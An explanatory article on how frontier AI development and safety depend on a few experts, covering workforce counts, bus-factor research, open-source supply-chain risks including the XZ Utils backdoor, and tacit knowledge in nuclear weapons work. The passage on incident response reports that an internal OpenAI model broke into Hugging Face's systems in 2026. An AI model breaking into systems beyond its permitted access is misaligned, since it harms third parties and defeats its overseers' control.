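# Dependence of advanced AI on a small expert workforce

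## The people who build, run and check advanced AI systems

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a few frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. The largest employ thousands of people each, but for many of the tasks that keep a system working and safe, only a small part of the staff has the skill, access or authority to take over. This has four consequences. Work can stall when key people leave. Someone with authorised access can do great harm. Staff can influence their employer's decisions because they are hard to replace. Human oversight is limited by how much the available experts have time to check. Some observers see this concentration as a weakness, while others value it as a check on executives who would otherwise control the technology alone. AI systems are also taking over more of the building and much of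 the checking, which changes all four consequences.

### The stages of an AI system's life

Research scientists choose a model's design, testing their choices on smaller models first, and data engineers collect and clean the very large body of data used to train it. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, so that its predictions improve. A large training run can last for months, and somebody has to watch it. If the error rate suddenly jumps, engineers must decide whether to continue, go back to a saved copy or look for a fault in the data.

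The people who maintain the computing infrastructure for training are often not the people who design models. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, describes lab teams that manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and need precise knowledge of the hardware. In a cluster of that size, some chip or cable is nearly always failing, so engineers have to isolate faults and restart work around the clock. The jobs are narrow. For example, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), an unofficial tracker of job advertisements, lists separate OpenAI openings for power management and for "collective communication", the software through which chips share their results during training.

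A freshly trained model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Staff then train it further with examples and rewards so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. MATS Research, an organisation that trains newcomers to AI safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about this and related work in late 2025. It found that at frontier labs, one group explores new safety methods and another builds them into products. The second group has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, getting facts right or following instructions. According to MATS Research, nobody can study that trade-off properly from outside a lab, and labs tend to fill these posts from their own engineering staff, who already know the company's systems.

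Before release, and often during training, testers measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and try to provoke bad behaviour. This may take a biologist or a professional hacker as well as a machine-learning engineer. Government institutes and independent evaluators, which also have small staffs, do some of this testing too. After release, other people monitor use. Automatic filters flag suspicious activity, and someone must judge whether a flagged case is an attack, a false alarm or a sign that the model itself is misbehaving. Security staff control who inside the company can access the training systems, and they protect the weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

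The last stage is responding to incidents. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took the episode as a sign of severe problems with how OpenAI's models behave, and noted that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of at least a partial halt to deal with them. In a case like this, responders must work out what the model did, cut off its access and decide what can safely keep running. Few people can do all of that, because it takes knowledge of the model, the computing systems around it and network security, plus the authority to switch things off.

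### Why the work never ends

Upkeep is the continuing work of running, repairing, retraining, securing and checking a system after its makers build it. Bridges need upkeep too, but AI systems also face attackers who study them for weaknesses, and a filter that stopped last year's attacks may miss this year's. Users give models tasks that no tester thought of. Chips wear out, suppliers change their software, and a model's knowledge of the world becomes outdated even if its weights stay the same.

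When a new model arrives, much of the testing has to start again. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, in a statement that thezvi quoted, expected a new model every couple of weeks, each raising the stakes of misuse and of models acting against their makers' intentions, and worried that protective work might not keep up. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, includes maintenance in the company's legal purpose: "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

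Statistics on the AI workforce tend to miss the people who monitor and secure finished systems. The most careful recent count of AI developers in the United States, discussed below, defines model development as designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling and deploying. That definition may exclude engineers who only monitor or secure a system after deployment, though the system could not run safely for long without them.

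### Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a person or part whose loss or error stops or corrupts the whole system. If only one engineer at a lab knows how to restore a damaged training run, the work can stop when that engineer resigns. A tired reviewer can let a bad change to the safety filters reach every user if nobody else has to approve it.

Concentrated expertise differs from a labour shortage, though the two can occur together. In a shortage, employers cannot find enough workers of some type, and any qualified applicant would help. When expertise is concentrated, particular people hold the knowledge or access, and even a hundred qualified applicants would not help immediately. MATS Research heard that many talented juniors want to enter AI safety, but organisations lack senior people to supervise them; each senior researcher can mentor only so many before quality drops.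 Employers therefore hire the few candidates who need little supervision. Juniors then have fewer places to gain senior-level experience, and the field still depends on a few experienced people despite having many applicants.

Job advertisements are poor evidence of whether a company is struggling to fill a post. In August 2026 the tracker FirstIn showed an OpenAI advertisement for a researcher in robustness and safety training that had been open for 3.2 years, one for an alignment researcher open for 2.0 years and one for an application security engineer open for 1.9 years. The tracker cannot show whether nobody can fill these posts or the company has hired many people through standing advertisements.

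Concentrated expertise also differs from concentrated corporate power, which concerns who may decide rather than who is able to do the work. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, although a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Those votes can settle who runs Anthropic, but they don't give anyone the skill to repair a broken cluster, and an engineer who has that skill may have no say in what the company trains on the cluster.

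A company can depend on a person for reasons other than technical skill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported for Fortune that the risks Anthropic described to investors included the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company could lose customers or political goodwill if a leader's reputation were damaged, even if no engineers left.

### How many people work at the labs

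On 28 July 2026 the researcher Andrew Trask searched LinkedIn and found 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind, a total of 26,259. Trask wanted to know what share of staff had signed an open letter on the pace of AI development, and thezvi reprinted the figures. The counts are approximate because they omit employees without a profile and can include contractors and people who have left, since LinkedIn members enter their own employer.

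One of the three totals can be checked. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The LinkedIn number is 5% higher even though it dates from two months earlier and the company was hiring fast, so the overcount in July was probably larger. The LinkedIn number is still close enough to use here. A bigger problem is that the totals mix researchers with salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and leave out people a lab relies on but another firm employs, such as the staff of a rented data centre.

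The Information reported, apparently in late 2023, that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 within the year and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and grew to 5.6 times that size over the next 21 months.

Fast hiring lowers the average time that employees have spent at a company. The investor Paul Kedrosky put the median at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is an outsider's estimate, but the company's own totals also suggest short tenures. Even if nobody had left since the end of 2024, the 940 people employed then would make up less than 18% of the 5,300, so more than four in five employees had been there for under 21 months. Many of the newcomers surely brought long experience from elsewhere, but they had no memory of how Anthropic's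 own systems came to be built as they are.

### The wider pool of AI developers

If a lab lost people, it would look for replacements among those who already build AI. Estimates of that group vary enormously, because "AI workforce" can mean people who build AI, people who use it in other jobs, or people whose jobs it may change. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) set out to count only US-based builders in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. They defined AI development jobs as those that require specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. This definition includes some project managers but excludes a business analyst who builds dashboards and knows machine learning only in outline.

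Experts read 1,023 job advertisements and marked 230 as AI development. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rules of thumb, some based on keywords and some on prompts to a language model, and used software to combine their outputs into rough labels for 50,000 advertisements. They trained a classifier on those labels to identify AI development jobs and tested it on 108 more advertisements that they had labelled by hand. The published accuracy figures imply that it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly included 7 of the 63 others.

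The classifier identified 1.6 million AI development advertisements among 484.6 million US job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, or about 0.3%. In 2025 it identified 331,445, about 0.8% of that year's total. To estimate the number of workers, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita multiplied the share of each occupation's advertisements that were for AI development by the number of people employed in that occupation. They assume, for example, that if half of the advertisements for data scientists involve building AI, half of working data scientists build it. The total was about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3% of US employment. CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million.

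The new figure is far more useful than the old one, but it has two limitations. First, as the paper acknowledges, nobody has tested directly whether shares among advertisements match shares among workers in AI jobs. Second, AI development jobs are so rare among all advertisements that even a tiny error rate matters. If a classifier wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the other advertisements, it would produce about 480,000 false hits, nearly a third of the 1.6 million. The classifier was tested on 108 advertisements, which is too few to rule out an error rate of that size.

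Even so, 519,000 is a rough and generous upper bound on the American reserve, because it includes people who build a recommendation system for a shop or adapt an existing model for a hospital. Job titles alone don't reliably identify AI developers, since 94% of advertisements for machine-learning engineers counted as AI development, but only 52% of those for data scientists did. The employees of the three labs would make up about 5% of the 519,000 even if all of them were included, wherever they live and whatever they do. Only a fraction of those employees have recent practice in training a frontier model.

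### The people who work on safety

The group that specialises in making AI safe is orders of magnitude smaller. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that in September 2025 it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), of whom some 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. McAleese listed the organisations in the field and made what the author called "an intuitive guess" at the staff of each, based on its team page, LinkedIn and its publications.

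McAleese fitted curves to the data since 2010 and estimated that technical staff grew 21% a year, technical organisations 24%, and the non-technical side roughly 30%. McAleese had earlier counted about 400 people in total for 2022. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years would be about 40% a year, but part of that rise comes from better counting, because the later list includes more organisations. If the fitted rates held, the field would have reached about 1,400 people by September 2026, though a new count could differ widely from this extrapolation.

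Some readers of the analysis thought its numbers were too low. One was surprised that it counted only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind (OpenAI had 15), and another put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that the count covers teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and acknowledged that many other employees may do safety work part of the time. A third reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and inferred that the current number of technical staff might be 50 to 100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200. This inference is shaky because McAleese had also changed the method for projecting staff numbers back in time, which by itself raises the figures for early years.

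These corrections don't change the general picture. McAleese put the number of people working on technical safety at the three labs at 85. Even three times that number would be only about 1% of the labs' headcount the following summer. It is harder to say whether that is too few. One commenter, citing a chatbot's web search, said the Human Genome Project needed only about 3,000 researchers. But that project had a fixed target and an end date, unlike the upkeep of AI systems.

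### The "100 people" claim

A much smaller number circulates in discussions of AI talent. The venture capitalist who wrote the Brookings commentary recalled an experienced AI engineer, unnamed in the piece, saying that "maybe 100 people" anywhere knew how to make a model as good as the best at the time.

This is weak evidence. The commentary gives the number second-hand, with a "maybe", from an unnamed technologist in an undated conversation, and doesn't explain who counted or how. It also argues that researchers have more power than their chief executives, which a tiny number would support, although it immediately adds that the number has grown as research and openly available models have spread.

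The claim is also vague about what it means to know how to make a model. The commentary names eight companies with groups that build the foundations of modern AI, among them Mistral, Databricks and xAI, so a hundred people would be about a dozen at each. That is a believable number for those who have directed a whole training effort and could do it again elsewhere, but too low for everyone whose work the effort needs, since data, chips, networks and later adjustment each have their own specialists. Probably no single person could do every part of making a frontier model.

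Since early 2025 the labs have also hired thousands of people, and more of them get practice with each new model. The commentary's pay figure of $5 million a year or more for standout researchers shows that employers considered some people very hard to replace, but not how many. The remark is best read as an insider's impression, from some time before 2025, that very few people could lead the work.

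### Why headcount does not measure dependence

A large AI company can depend on a very small group of people. Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees trains its models on 100,000 chips, and five engineers maintain the communication software that lets the chips pool their results. Hundreds of their colleagues are excellent programmers, but none has repaired this software during a training run. Then an update to the network equipment starts to corrupt the results. The five engineers could trace the fault within a day. If a competitor had hired all five the month before, their colleagues would first have to learn how the software works, which would delay the run for weeks.

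Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, based on EconoTimes's account of its filing. Only part of that would sit idle during a three-week wait for five people, who make up 0.1% of the staff, but even a modest part would be a very large sum to lose.

If the lab doubles to 10,000 employees by hiring salespeople and product engineers, the five fall to 0.05% of the staff, but the lab depends on them just as much. If it instead has five more engineers learn the software and practise repairing it, the lab could lose the original five and keep training models, possibly with no change in headcount. Software engineers call the smallest number of departures that would stall a project its bus factor, and they have to work it out task by task.

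## Bus factor: how many departures would stop the work

The bus factor, also called the truck factor, usually means the smallest number of people whose loss would leave a project in serious trouble. It covers resignations as well as accidents.

Programmers have long worried about projects that depend on one person. In 1994 an employee of a US government standards institute posted an imaginary death notice for Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, on the programming language's mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) retell the episode in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* and note that Python later gained a large community of developers. Much of today's AI software is written in Python.

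The definition does not specify what counts as serious trouble or how much people must know to keep a project going. Any published bus factor therefore depends on how the researchers decided both.

### Estimating it from code history

Programmers usually store their code in a version control system, which records who made each change and when. Avelino and colleagues use this record to work out who could maintain each file. For every developer and every file they compute a "degree of authorship":

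DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, AC is the number made by everyone else, and ln is the natural logarithm. Creating a file adds as much to the score as nearly seven later changes. Each change by someone else lowers the score, but by less than the one before. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

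The researchers then divide each developer's score by the highest score anyone has for that file. A developer counts as an author if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293, so a file can have several authors. Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it 10 times, Ben changes it 20 times and Chi changes it twice. Their scores are 5.02, 5.75 and 2.52. Ana's is 87% of Ben's, so both are authors, while Chi fails both tests.

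Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after inspecting 120 files from six popular projects. As a check, they ranked each file's developers by how many of its current lines each had last changed. Of the developers the formula picked as authors, 64% ranked first and 91% ranked in the top three.

In the second stage, the program removes the developer who authors the most files and counts the files that have no author left. If more than half of all files have none, it stops, and the number of people removed is the bus factor. Otherwise it removes the next developer and counts again.

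In a hypothetical project of ten files, Ana authors files 1–6, Ben authors 5–9, and Chi authors 9 and 10. Ana has the most files, so she leaves first. Files 1–4 lose their only author, but Ben still covers 5 and 6. When Ben leaves as well, files 5–8 also have no author. Eight of the ten files are now orphaned, so the bus factor is 2.

This shortcut can miss the smallest damaging group and so make a project look safer than it is. Suppose instead that Dev and Eve jointly author four of the ten files, while Ben and Chi are each the sole author of three others. The program removes Dev, then Eve, then Ben, and returns 3. But losing just Ben and Chi would orphan six files, so the true answer is 2.

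The result also depends heavily on which files researchers include. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers, had a bus factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues counted the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers contribute, and 2 when they left them out.

### What happened to popular projects

In 2016 Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The bus factor was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%. They then asked the developers whether the results were right, and got usable answers for 62 projects. For 49 of these, the developers agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main developers. For only 30, they agreed at least partly that losing those people would be a disaster. For 27, they disagreed, mostly because they expected someone else to take over.

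*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects with at least two years of history. About 57% had a bus factor of 1 and 25% had a bus factor of 2. The study counted developers as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this rule, 315 projects (16%) had at some point lost all their key developers. A few of these losses may have been long breaks, since 18% of key developers had at some time returned after more than a year away.

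Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one more person took on enough of the work to become a key developer. In 86% of the survivors, one new key developer was enough. Of the survivors, 64% recovered within a year, and recovery became less likely with each further year. About half of the survivors relied only on people who had contributed before the loss, and the rest had help from newcomers.

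The researchers also heard from 33 of the rescuers. The most common motive, which 53% gave, was that they used the software themselves, and 41% said friendly and active owners or members had helped. The main obstacles were lack of time and lack of permission to change the main copy of the code, because the people who could grant it had disappeared. Surviving projects were younger when they lost their developers, with a median age of three years, compared with four for those that did not survive.

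The developers who expected a successor were right in some cases, but more than half of the projects did not find one. A frontier lab can pay for replacements, an advantage that one developer of a funded project pointed out in the 2016 survey. But unlike these projects, it keeps its code private, so no outside user can learn the system over several years and step in when the staff leave. Avelino and colleagues caution against applying their results to closed software.

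### Newer counts

Later studies also find that most projects depend on very few people, but their figures vary widely. In *Abandonment and Resilience*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2025) calculated the bus factor of more than 36,000 open-source projects and found that 89% had lost their whole core team at least once, usually within the first three years. Only 27% of the abandoned projects attracted a new key developer. The 2019 study's figure of 16% is far lower, probably largely because it covered only the most popular projects, which have more users who might help. The newer figures are likely the better guide for an obscure package.

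Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, examined almost all public projects, some 189.9 million, and counted the fewest developers who together made half of each project's changes. One person was enough in 96.5% of cases, but most of these projects must be personal ones that nobody else relies on, so the percentage is weak evidence about important software. The more useful finding is that programs overestimate the bus factor when they count a developer's several names or e-mail addresses as different people. Merging these aliases, which many developers have, reduced the number of projects that appeared to rest on two or more people from 18.7 million to 6.7 million.

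Parts of a large project can depend on one person even when the project as a whole does not. *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects* (Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 large open-source projects, including PyTorch and NumPy, two libraries that much AI software uses. In 52.5% of the projects, three people or fewer had written at least half of the current lines, and in 87% of the individual files, one person had. In the text editor Emacs, it took nine people to account for half the lines, but that project-wide count does not show that a single person had written most of the scripts that configure it for installation.

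Bus factor estimates depend so much on the method that a single figure is hard to interpret. Avelino and colleagues put the bus factor of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, at 57 without its hardware drivers. Pilone and colleagues' measure gave 360. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, got 604 with a formula that also includes how many lines people added and how recently. All three results suggest that one resignation would not endanger Linux, but a manager could not plan around any of these numbers.

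### The open-source software under AI systems

Even secretive labs build on software that outsiders maintain. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) traces what a typical AI system needs, starting from 48 open-source projects. These have 4,664 direct dependencies (packages they use) and 11,508 indirect ones (packages those packages need). The total is 392 million lines of code.

The famous projects in such a stack are fairly well staffed. Cury and Avelino calculated a bus factor of 149 for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, though only 6 for AutoGPT, an early program for running AI agents. Small, little-known packages are more likely to be the weak points. If a lab used 1,000 of them and each had a 1% chance per year of losing its last maintainer, the lab should expect about ten such losses every year. Most would do no immediate harm, because the existing code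 keeps working, but if someone discovered a security flaw, no maintainer would be there to fix it.

This also affects the tools for checking AI. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) catalogues 28 open-source tools, written by academics, companies and individuals, that test whether models withstand manipulated inputs and similar attacks. Relatively few support large language models. An evaluator who relies on such a tool may have to maintain it if its author moves on.

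In 2024 an attacker exploited XZ Utils, a set of file-compression programs that many Linux systems include and that one tired volunteer maintained. The volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it since designing its file format in the 2000s. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements in October 2021. From April 2022 two other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," one wrote. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". The two accounts were probably fakes, created to make him hand over control.

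By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and The Intercept (2024) reported that, as co-maintainer, Tan did not need anyone's approval. In March 2023 Tan began publishing the releases. In February 2024 Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. Tan added the script that activated it only to the packaged release, where people reading the main code would not see it. On certain Linux systems, the resulting backdoor let the attacker run commands without logging in. The developer Andres Freund found it on 28 March, nearly five weeks after the first infected release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions.

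Collin had followed the obvious advice for a project with a bus factor of 1 and found a second maintainer for XZ, Tan. But Collin had no spare time to check Tan's work, so adding him made the project more dangerous. The recovery then depended on Collin again. Collin, who signs as Larhzu (2024), explained on the project's website that only he had ever had access to the main site and its copy of the code, and that Tan had controlled only what was on GitHub. Distributions could return to older versions without Collin's help, but clean new releases appeared only on 29 May, two months after the discovery.

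Attackers have also reached software made specifically for AI. Two 2026 papers on Python packages, *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* and *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries*, list LiteLLM beside XZ Utils as the target of a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a component to reach the people who use it. LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. A shortage of maintainers let the attacker into XZ, but the LiteLLM case doesn't show that the same thing happened there.

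### Why extra people help less than expected

A simple model shows why a second and third expert seem so valuable. Suppose n people can do a job, and each leaves within a year with probability p, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them leave is pⁿ. If p is 20%, the chance of losing everyone is 20% with one expert, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three.

But people who work together often leave for the same reason. A competitor may hire the whole team, a sponsor may withdraw its money, or a dispute may drive everyone out. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event removes several safeguards at once. If the chance of such a group exit is 2% per year, the total annual risk is 2% plus 98% of pⁿ.

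| People who can do the job | Risk of losing all, if they leave independently | Risk with a 2% chance of a group exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.00001% |

Adding a second person cuts the risk by almost three-quarters, but adding more after the third or fourth reduces it little further. No number of extra people can bring the risk below 2% if the same event would remove them all. To go lower, a lab would have to make a group exit less likely or find backups it would not affect, such as people in another team or organisation.

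The model also assumes that nobody replaces a person who leaves until the year is over. If a lab could train a successor in three months, both experts would have to leave within about the same three months to stop the work. At the same 20% yearly departure rate, that happens in roughly 1.2% of years instead of 4%. Fast training therefore helps against separate departures, but does much less after a group exit, when nobody remains to do the training.

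The open-source data suggest that common causes of departure matter in practice. In the 2019 study, projects with a bus factor of 1 made up 55% of the sample and 66% of the losses, so about a fifth of them lost their key developer. If people left independently at that rate, projects with two key developers would lose both about 4% of the time, and larger groups would all leave even less often. But about 12% of the projects with two or more key developers lost them all. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because a project's bus factor changes over time.

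*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) also suggests that departures within a team are not independent. With other factors held equal, adding 1 to the logarithm of the number of core authors (about 2.7 times as many people, if the logarithm is natural) lowered the rate at which projects went dormant by only 20%. Under the independent model, going from one person to three would have cut the risk of losing everyone by 96%. Dormancy isn't quite the same as losing everyone, since people also stop working on software they consider finished, but that reason also applies to the whole team at once.

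Even a large team can disappear. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, had a bus factor of 6, and all six developers had joined in 2011, its first year. Five had made their last change by May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015. A non-profit organisation had funded the project, and Avelino and colleagues noticed that its website had not changed since 2014. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the team and its funding declined together. Groups of employees have also left AI labs together, and a well-paid team whose members share a view of their employer is an obvious candidate to do the same.

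### What the measure misses

Code history shows who wrote an AI system's code, but little about the operational work that also keeps the system running. An engineer may spend the night isolating broken chips and restarting a training run without changing any code, and so may the people who decide whether a strange result justifies stopping the run. *Measuring Software Resilience Using Socially Aware Truck Factor Estimation* identifies a similar gap in large open-source projects, where the usual estimates tend to ignore influential people in managerial roles. It proposes adding evidence from discussions, such as who answers whom when users report problems.

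Even that would capture only what people write down in public. One developer in the 2016 survey objected that "the truck factor is mostly concerned with institutional memory getting lost", and that no automatic system could measure this unless all of a project's communication were public. The formula can also keep counting people as authors after they have stopped working on a file. If creating a file counts as one change, a creator who never touched it again would still be an author after a colleague had changed it eleven times, though the creator may by then remember nothing about it.

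People who know how to fix a system may lack the passwords or authority to do it. Several of the rescuers in the 2019 study understood the code well but could not get permission to change the main copy. At a lab, five engineers might know how to repair a safety filter while only one can approve the repair for release. The bus factor calculated from code history could then be 5, but it would be 1 for an urgent fix at night.

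Finally, the method assumes that people know the code recorded under their names, which becomes less certain as AI writes more of it. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for explicit signs of AI use in changes to about 1,800 important open-source projects. The share of changes with such signs rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The true share of changes made with AI must be higher, since many developers don't disclose that they used it.

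Cury and Avelino simulated how AI-written code could change bus factor estimates. They first found 1,672 cases in which programmers had copied code from ChatGPT into a file and linked to the conversation. The copied share averaged 39%. Then, in 24 popular projects, they removed 39% of the lines that developers had added in a random selection of files, as if AI had written them. The selection ranged from 10% to 50% of each developer's files across five scenarios. Of the 120 bus factors they recalculated, 87 changed, and all but one of those fell, typically by two people. TensorFlow's bus factor fell from 149 to 144, while AutoGPT's stayed at 6.

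The simulation does not credit developers with knowing copied lines, although some surely read and understood them. It therefore shows how sensitive the measure is, but does not measure how much knowledge anyone has lost. A lab that wants to know its real bus factor would do better to have the usual experts stand aside for a day while their colleagues try to repair a fault.

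## Knowledge that leaves with people

If colleagues fail such a test, better manuals may not be enough. An expert's skill includes tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a list of instructions, for example. Explicit knowledge fits into words, equations or computer code, so anyone can copy and store it. In an essay in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that widely copied explicit knowledge would survive anything short of social catastrophe, while a skill that nobody practises decays and can die out. Later generations may recover it, but without complete instructions, relearning it may be as hard as inventing it was.

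### Diagnosing a failing training run

Training a large model takes this kind of skill. When Google trained PaLM, a language model described in 2022, the error rate suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions, at irregular intervals. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, which fixed the problem. The same batches caused no jump when the engineers fed them to a different saved copy, so the cause was apparently a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model, rather than bad data alone. Smaller versions of the model never had the problem, so nobody could have practised the repair on a cheaper model beforehand.

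Google published its remedy, skipping data, but an engineer who has only read about it still has to decide whether a new jump in the error rate calls for it. The error rate may fall again by itself. A chip may be returning wrong numbers without crashing, and skipping data would not fix that. Or the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, may be too high for this stage of training. Someone who has watched several runs has seen such problems develop and can guess which to check first.

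Newcomers can learn a great deal from written records of earlier training runs. In 2022, Meta published the logbook from training its OPT-175B model. Hardware faults had forced its engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times in about two months. The leading labs presumably keep better logs in private, but new chips and larger models bring faults that existing logs don't cover.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

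The best-known argument that a major technology depends on tacit knowledge concerns the atomic bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. The physics would remain in textbooks, but after perhaps two generations, a government that wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the technology.

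They used three kinds of evidence. The first is the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The idea of the bomb was essentially complete by early 1943, and the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, had thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as how to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles and detonate it at every point at once. Textbook physics was clearly not enough, but this doesn't prove that the rest of what the laboratory needed to know was tacit, because some of it was ordinary knowledge that nobody had discovered yet.

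The second kind of evidence, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the US weapons laboratories, bears more directly on tacit knowledge. By the late 1980s designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement about which results to trust. They considered a prediction pretty good if a test explosion came within 25% of it. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and given up. New recruits needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and interviewees estimated that there were only fifty to seventy experienced designers. One of them, John Richter, had worked on 42 warheads by the time he retired (Fialka, *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, The Wall Street Journal), compared with the 45 that China's entire programme had built and tested.

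These witnesses had an interest in the answer. As MacKenzie acknowledges, some had made the same point while arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and it may also have flattered an elite whose jobs were at risk. They had also worked mainly on compact, highly optimised weapons, in which small errors matter more than in simpler, heavier designs.

The third kind of evidence is how the bomb spread to other countries. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb in 1945. The Soviet team still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. But the Soviet Union also had to create an industry to produce plutonium, so the four years are weak evidence of how long it took to acquire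 the design skills alone.

Evidence from other cases is mixed. A second American laboratory, Livermore, had access to Los Alamos's documents but little personal help, and its first two tests failed in 1953, though it had deliberately chosen an untried design. Countries that developed the bomb later, mostly without much contact with earlier teams, all seem to have succeeded on their first test, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument. MacKenzie concedes that newcomers know the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, can borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and may find simpler routes to a crude weapon.

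The evidence therefore supports the claim that losing the experts makes a restart slower and more expensive, which is a weaker claim than "uninvention". No country has tested the full argument. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 but kept maintaining its stockpile, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) described a division that preserves weapons knowledge and teaches it to new staff.

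### Fogbank

The closest thing to a real test involved Fogbank, a classified material in some American warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, ended production in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, decided to make more to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

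The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build the new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in a small surviving pilot plant, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. Funding for the pilot plant ran out after 2003, and although it resumed in 2004, staff did fewer experiments than planned. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

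In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The NNSA launched an effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but could not fix the problem in time. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

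Official accounts differed on whether the country had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied losing the recipe, though it admitted that retirements had complicated the work. It also said that the new material was at least as good as the old. But the Los Alamos laboratory's weapons journal reported that same year that the agency had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of the material, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

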